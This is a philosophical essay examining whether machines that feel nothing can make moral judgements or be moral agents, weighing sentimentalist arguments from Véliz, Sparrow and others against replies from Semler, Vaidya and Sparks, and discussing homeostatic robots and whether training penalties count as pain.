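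1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and can answer to other people for what it does.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to understand it, and only a being that has felt pain or pleasure can understand what it means to hurt someone.
3. The agent also has to care about the reason, and a being that feels nothing cares about nothing.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

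Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, she says that a robot that carries people's shopping doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so the shopper's struggle is only an instruction to it.

The conclusion is about moral agency, which requires more than moral judgement. Three-year-olds can distinguish a moral wrong, such as hitting, from a breach of convention, such as talking in class, but nobody holds them fully responsible for what they do. A machine might likewise judge acts wrong without being a moral agent. The second and third premises matter most for our question.

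Véliz supported her view by writing that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. That claim is now out of date, since people often argue language models out of their answers. But this doesn't refute her, because a zombie, which behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing, would also change its answer when someone argued with it.

### Understanding what a burn is

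According to Véliz, people deciding what to do imagine the consequences and flinch as they remember what pain is like. She thinks some experience of pain and pleasure is enough for people to sympathise with pain they haven't felt, so someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that even this much isn't necessary. She uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding, in which a person understands that an act is wrong if they grasp how its wrongness depends on the reasons for it. They can show this by explaining their verdict and applying the same reasons to new cases. A teacher checks whether a pupil understands a topic by asking questions about it, not by asking what understanding it feels like. The feeling would be a poor guide anyway, since people often feel that they understand things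 they don't.

Several of her examples prove less than she needs. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally, and someone who has never been betrayed by a friend can know enough about disloyalty to avoid it. But these people have been frightened or let down in other ways, so they are like the person who has never given birth, whom Véliz already allows for. The two philosophers disagree about a mind to which nothing has ever mattered.

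Semler has a better argument for that case. People have a concept of pain that they apply to others from the outside, as well as the one they apply to themselves. She compares this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about the world but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they take for granted that she already has the concept of red. If so, a machine could have the concept of pain without feeling it, and know that pain counts against an act.

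An opponent can answer that pain differs from red because the feeling the machine lacks is the very thing that makes burns matter, while Mary's never having seen red makes no difference to how anyone should treat a tomato. This is a serious reply, but it treats two kinds of knowledge as one. A judge might know that the burn is awful for the child, and how awful it is compared with other things that could happen to her. A judge might also know what that awfulness is like. The first kind of knowledge seems to be enough to work out that the man's amusement can't justify the burn, that an anaesthetic would change the case, and that burning a cat is wrong for much the same reason.

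Because the machine relies on what people tell it about pain, its knowledge of harm is easier to corrupt than theirs. But it may still be knowledge, so the second premise looks too strong as a claim about moral judgement.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

A machine that feels nothing lacks both affect and every other kind of experience, and an objection to one lack is easily mistaken for an objection to the other. A thought experiment in the philosopher David Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022) helps separate them. He imagines Vulcans, named after Mr Spock's people in *Star Trek*, who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. (Spock himself has emotions but controls them.) They can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping those around them. Chalmers uses them to ask whether only beings that can suffer matter morally, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill a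 Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work.

We can also ask whether a Vulcan could make moral judgements. Suppose one is standing beside the stove. She sees the child's hand and hears the screaming. If she touched the metal, she would feel the heat but not mind it. She knows that the child minds it terribly. She says that the man is doing wrong, explains why, and injures herself getting the child away from him.

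By Véliz's standard, the Vulcan doesn't understand what the man has done. She accepts that there could be consciousness without pleasure or pain, but she thinks pleasure and pain matter most for moral agency. Yet it seems harder to deny that the Vulcan has made a moral judgement than to deny it of a computer that prints the same words. Anyone who shares this reaction has reason to suspect that the computer's lack of consciousness troubles them, rather than its lack of emotions specifically. That would be a reason to think moral judgement requires consciousness, but it wouldn't support sentimentalism.

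The reaction may not be trustworthy, because readers may picture a very calm human being who still has plenty of feelings. Sharon Street thought readers made a similar mistake with Parfit's example of a man indifferent to his future agony, by picturing the wrong man. If wanting something partly consists of feeling a certain way about it, a Vulcan with goals is impossible. Semler doesn't rely on Vulcans, because she argues that moral agency needs no experience of any kind. She also thinks that existing AI systems aren't moral agents, since they lack the mental states needed for intentional action.

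### Being moved without feeling anything

The third premise of the zombie argument comes from Hume, as Véliz says. She thinks a machine's values can be no more than items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She considers the reply that advanced AI systems will have drives, such as self-protection, and answers that the word is misleading because a human drive is a felt pull. But this answer repeats the premise without supporting it. A consistent agent acts on its ranking without any felt pull, and that may be enough for motivational internalism.

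Semler defends the view that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the board needn't feel anything about the marker. People also make moral decisions when they feel no pull, or equal pulls in opposite directions, and sometimes they feel a strong pull towards the wrong act. Véliz could reply that all these people have felt the force of such reasons at other times. This is true, but it makes feeling part of how they acquired their desires, and a machine might acquire its desires in some other way.

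The political philosopher John Rawls held that, for the purposes of politics, a person is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what would make their own life go well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a being that felt nothing could have both capacities and would then be our equal in moral status.

Someone with a sense of justice understands principles of justice, applies them, and acts because of them instead of merely in accordance with them. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only when an inspector is watching acts in accordance with honesty. Rawls excluded people like him because they stop cooperating as soon as cheating benefits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that what matters is how firmly someone keeps to the principles when circumstances change. Researchers can test this in a machine by putting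 it in the majority and then in the minority in a vote, and checking whether it follows the same principles both times. No one can test a human being this thoroughly, and Kant thought that people couldn't be certain even of their own motives.

Firmness alone doesn't make a verdict a moral judgement. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include software that intercepts a system's forbidden actions among the mechanisms that could take the place of felt commitment. But this software could block those actions reliably without the system being committed to any moral principle, just as handcuffs can stop a thief from stealing without making him respect property. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also suggest looking inside the system to find out whether the principles are causing its decisions. This is a better test because it distinguishes a system that acts on its principles from one that is only restrained,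 and it doesn't involve feeling either.

One objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a machine, just as showing a profit is not good for a spreadsheet. The reply is that people also have aims unconnected with how they feel. An artist may care only about her work and be indifferent to her own happiness. On this view, caring about others is also not the same as having warm feelings towards them, and a machine could give weight to someone's flourishing for that person's own sake.

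Howells-Whitaker and Lazar then imagine a society in which such machines have worked alongside people and obeyed its principles of justice. The humans keep all the proceeds, on the ground that the machines lack real understanding. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this supposedly superior, conscious kind of understanding "champagne understanding" and conclude that it would add nothing of note to fair cooperation.

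This is a good argument about how to divide the proceeds, but it does less to settle whether a machine can make moral judgements. Rawls designed his idea of a person to avoid disputed theories of the mind. Citizens who disagree about whether anyone has a soul can still agree about who may vote. Similarly, they could agree to treat a machine as a citizen without agreeing that it really judges anything unjust. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe current AI systems have either capacity, and they expect that someone would have to build them in deliberately.

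### Anger as a judgement

Perhaps machines could have some of the emotions that sentimentalists require. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that they could have anger. Suppose a colleague cheats a woman and she is furious. She calms her body through meditation and slow breathing until she feels nothing. She still judges that the colleague wronged her, and next week she may act on that judgement. Vaidya holds that she is still angry, so neither the feeling nor the racing heart is essential to anger. What remains is a judgement, which a sufficiently intelligent machine could make.

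One might object that her original anger has gone and a milder kind has replaced it. Vaidya replies that we would then have to count a new kind of anger every time her pulse dropped slightly. This is a good reply to the claim that each variation is a separate emotion, but not to Prinz's idea that her attitude is a disposition to feel. She would probably feel furious again if she gave up her breathing exercises, whereas the machine has never been disposed to feel anything.

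Vaidya also concedes that rage, sympathy, empathy and compassion are essentially feelings. Hume built his theory on sympathy. And if anger consists of judging that someone has done wrong, a machine has to be able to make that judgement before it can be angry, so its anger can't be what makes it capable of moral judgement.

### Standing back from a goal

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thinks that most proposals for moral machines fail because the machines couldn't question their own motives, a problem that has little to do with feeling. On his account, someone capable of moral judgement can ask, whatever she wants to do, whether it would be good, and the answer can change what she does. A utilitarian who couldn't wonder whether it is right to maximise happiness would only be applying a formula. A theorem prover with a moral rule in its premises does the same. A system that predicts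 human verdicts doesn't question its motives either, and Sparks worries that it would preserve the moral errors of one time and place.

He looks for something better in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. An ordinary system can't assess whether its reward is worth pursuing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that have no fixed goal, but stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. This would help to avoid giving a machine a goal that, like King Midas's wish, isn't what we really want. But people sometimes want terrible things. Sparks argues that evil preferences should count for nothing even if everyone has them, so a machine that was certain an act would satisfy people should still be able to assess whether the act was right.

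Uncertainty gives a machine less distance from its goals than one might expect. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the correct reward is $R_1$ and a 40 per cent chance that it is $R_2$. Once it has nothing more to learn, the standard theory tells it to maximise

$$0.6R_1 + 0.4R_2$$

This is just another fixed goal. Sparks wonders whether there is a deeper kind of uncertainty that probabilities can't express, but he doesn't claim to know how a machine could have it. He sees no reason to think it's impossible to build a machine that makes moral judgements.

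His requirement may be too demanding. A small child who insists that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it has made a moral judgement, though she has probably never examined her deepest motives. The requirement more plausibly describes what adults can do when they think well.

It is also unclear what a machine would use to judge a goal once it had stepped back from it. If it used another goal, it could question that one too, and the questions would continue as they do for Hume's man who is asked why he exercises. A sentimentalist will say that people stop when they reach a feeling. They might instead stop when their aims and principles fit together. A machine could also achieve this, but the agent with reversed preferences could do so just as well.

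### Advice from someone with a life

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and imagines a man named Adam whose father is in hospital in a coma. With aggressive treatment, his father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Unsure what to do, Adam consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists with astounding accuracy. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

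Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow, although nobody would think less of Adam for using an app to calculate mortgage interest. Anyone can do that calculation for him, but the decision about his father remains his own, and he is the one who would feel any remorse over it.

People can ask for moral advice, but Sparrow thinks its value depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss and banal on a tea towel. A machine has lived through nothing that could give its words weight, and it has no face or voice that could show whether it meant them. He concludes that it can advise Adam only in the way a book can. He also thinks its own decisions wouldn't be ethical decisions, because it makes no sense to suppose that guilt could ruin a machine's life.

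Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that Adam is paralysed by distress and has little time. Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices, offers to help him find the decision that fits his own values and his father's. Adam accepts, knowing that he is still responsible for the decision. Relying on Hal in this way no longer seems shallow. Gogoshin adds that someone might read a moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about its author, and rightly take it to heart. But Hal may have no values of its own, as Gogoshin acknowledges, so the case shows that a machine can be a useful adviser but does not settle whether it makes moral judgements.

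The original argument is mainly about authority and responsibility, and people can make judgements without having much of either. A glib student who has never lost anyone may judge that Adam should keep his father alive. We might give the student's opinion little weight, but it is a moral judgement and may be correct. The emphasis on faces also seems excessive. A stroke can leave someone unable to move or speak, and nobody infers that he can't feel remorse. Sparrow could reply that we know he can from the life he led before the stroke.

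Véliz worries that designers and managers will escape responsibility if people blame algorithms, and notes that locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it. These are good reasons not to let companies shift blame to their machines, but they aren't evidence about whether a machine can judge an act wrong. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents whom others can hold responsible, and a machine might conceivably be only the first kind.

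Still, the complaint about Adam's app is partly right, because the app has nothing at stake even though Adam may lose his father if its advice is bad.

### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 the roboticist Minoru Asada, of Osaka University, suggested building robots with an artificial nervous system for pain. Soft sensors would let a robot distinguish a gentle stroke from a damaging blow. The robot would then learn to connect its own pain with the sight of others being hurt, and Asada hoped that empathy and eventually morality would develop from this.

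In the same year Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who developed the somatic-marker hypothesis, proposed machines that have to keep themselves in working order. Living bodies keep their temperature, water and so on within narrow limits, which biologists call homeostasis, and Damasio thinks feelings are how a mind registers whether this is going well. A robot made of soft, easily damaged materials that had to look after itself would have something at stake. Man and Damasio thought this might be a step towards real feeling, and that engineers could then tie the robot's feelings to those of people.

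In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had worked out how homeostasis could provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, each internal quantity $h_i$, such as temperature or battery charge, has an ideal value $h_i^*$. The machine's need is

$$D = \sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2$$

and its reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces $D$. Take a robot whose ideal temperature is 30 degrees. If it is at 35 and cools to 32, its need falls from 25 to 4, so it earns 21. If it is already at 30 and cools by the same three degrees, its need rises from 0 to 9 and it loses 9. Nobody had to tell it that cooling is good or bad, though somebody had to choose the ideal temperature.

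Such a machine breaks the symmetry between good and bad in one respect. An agent with reversed preferences satisfies every rule of logic as well as the original does, but a robot that tried to increase its need would overheat and stop. This explains why we would expect to meet more robots that try to reduce their need than robots that try to increase it, much as natural selection explains why parents want to feed their babies. The risk of overheating gives the robot a reason of sorts to protect itself, but no reason to protect a child.

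In 2025 Naoto Yoshida and Man tested what would make simulated agents help each other when each had to maintain its own internal state. In some versions an agent could observe its partner's state, and in others the partner's distress also worsened the agent's own state. Across three simple environments, helping emerged only when the states were linked. Hume might have expected this, since knowing about the partner's distress did not lead an agent to help unless the distress also affected it. But the link was arithmetic, and nobody suggests that the agents needed to feel it. The programmers who added it had also decided that the partner's distress should matter to the agent.

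In 2025 a team at the City University of Hong Kong described an electronic skin for robots that copies a human reflex. When a blow exceeds a set strength, the skin sends a signal straight to the motors, so the arm withdraws without waiting for the central processor. But people often pull a hand off a stove before it starts to hurt, so the reflex is the part of the human response to injury that least resembles pain.

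### Whether a penalty hurts

If a penalty in training were itself pain, engineers would have been building machines that suffer for decades. The simplest version of this idea, that a negative reward is pain and a positive one pleasure, can't be right. Suppose a robot gets −10 for every second it touches something hot and 0 otherwise. Its aim is to maximise the total of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

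$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If the engineer adds 10 to every reward, the robot gets 0 for touching hot things and 10 otherwise. As long as its task never ends, the total rises by $10/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the robot does, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best way to behave is therefore the same, although none of the rewards is negative any more, and it would be odd if this change had ended the robot's suffering.

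A better candidate is the prediction error, the difference between how well things went and how well the system expected them to go. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change this error once the system's expectations have risen to match. But the error disappears when the system fully expects the penalty, whereas an injection hurts even a patient who expects it.

Animal studies provide some evidence that reward and pleasure are different. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that the activity of brain cells that release dopamine is much like a prediction error, increasing when a reward is better than expected. But Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer sought food, yet still licked their lips when sugar was put in their mouths, as healthy rats and human babies do. Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting, not liking. So the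 brain signal most like a machine's reward doesn't seem to be pleasure, even in an animal that feels pleasure.

A functionalist, who thinks a mental state is whatever plays the right part in a system, can accept all this. Pain seizes attention, interrupts other plans, lingers, and makes whoever has it want it to stop. A training penalty only changes future behaviour. In the case of a language model, the training program uses the penalty to adjust the model, which needn't register it at all. A robot that had to protect a fragile body might have a state that comes much closer to playing the whole part of pain. On Armstrong's account of pain, it could even suffer. Those who think pain is a felt quality will say the robot might do everything a suffering animal does and feel nothing, and no experiment so far has ruled that out.

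If Asada's robot did feel pain, it would know firsthand what a burn is like, which Véliz says algorithms don't, and it would want to avoid burns. But the man at the stove also knows what a burn is like and avoids burns, so the robot would still need some reason to care about anyone else's burns. It would also be a new creature that could suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 that the risk of such suffering justifies a ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.
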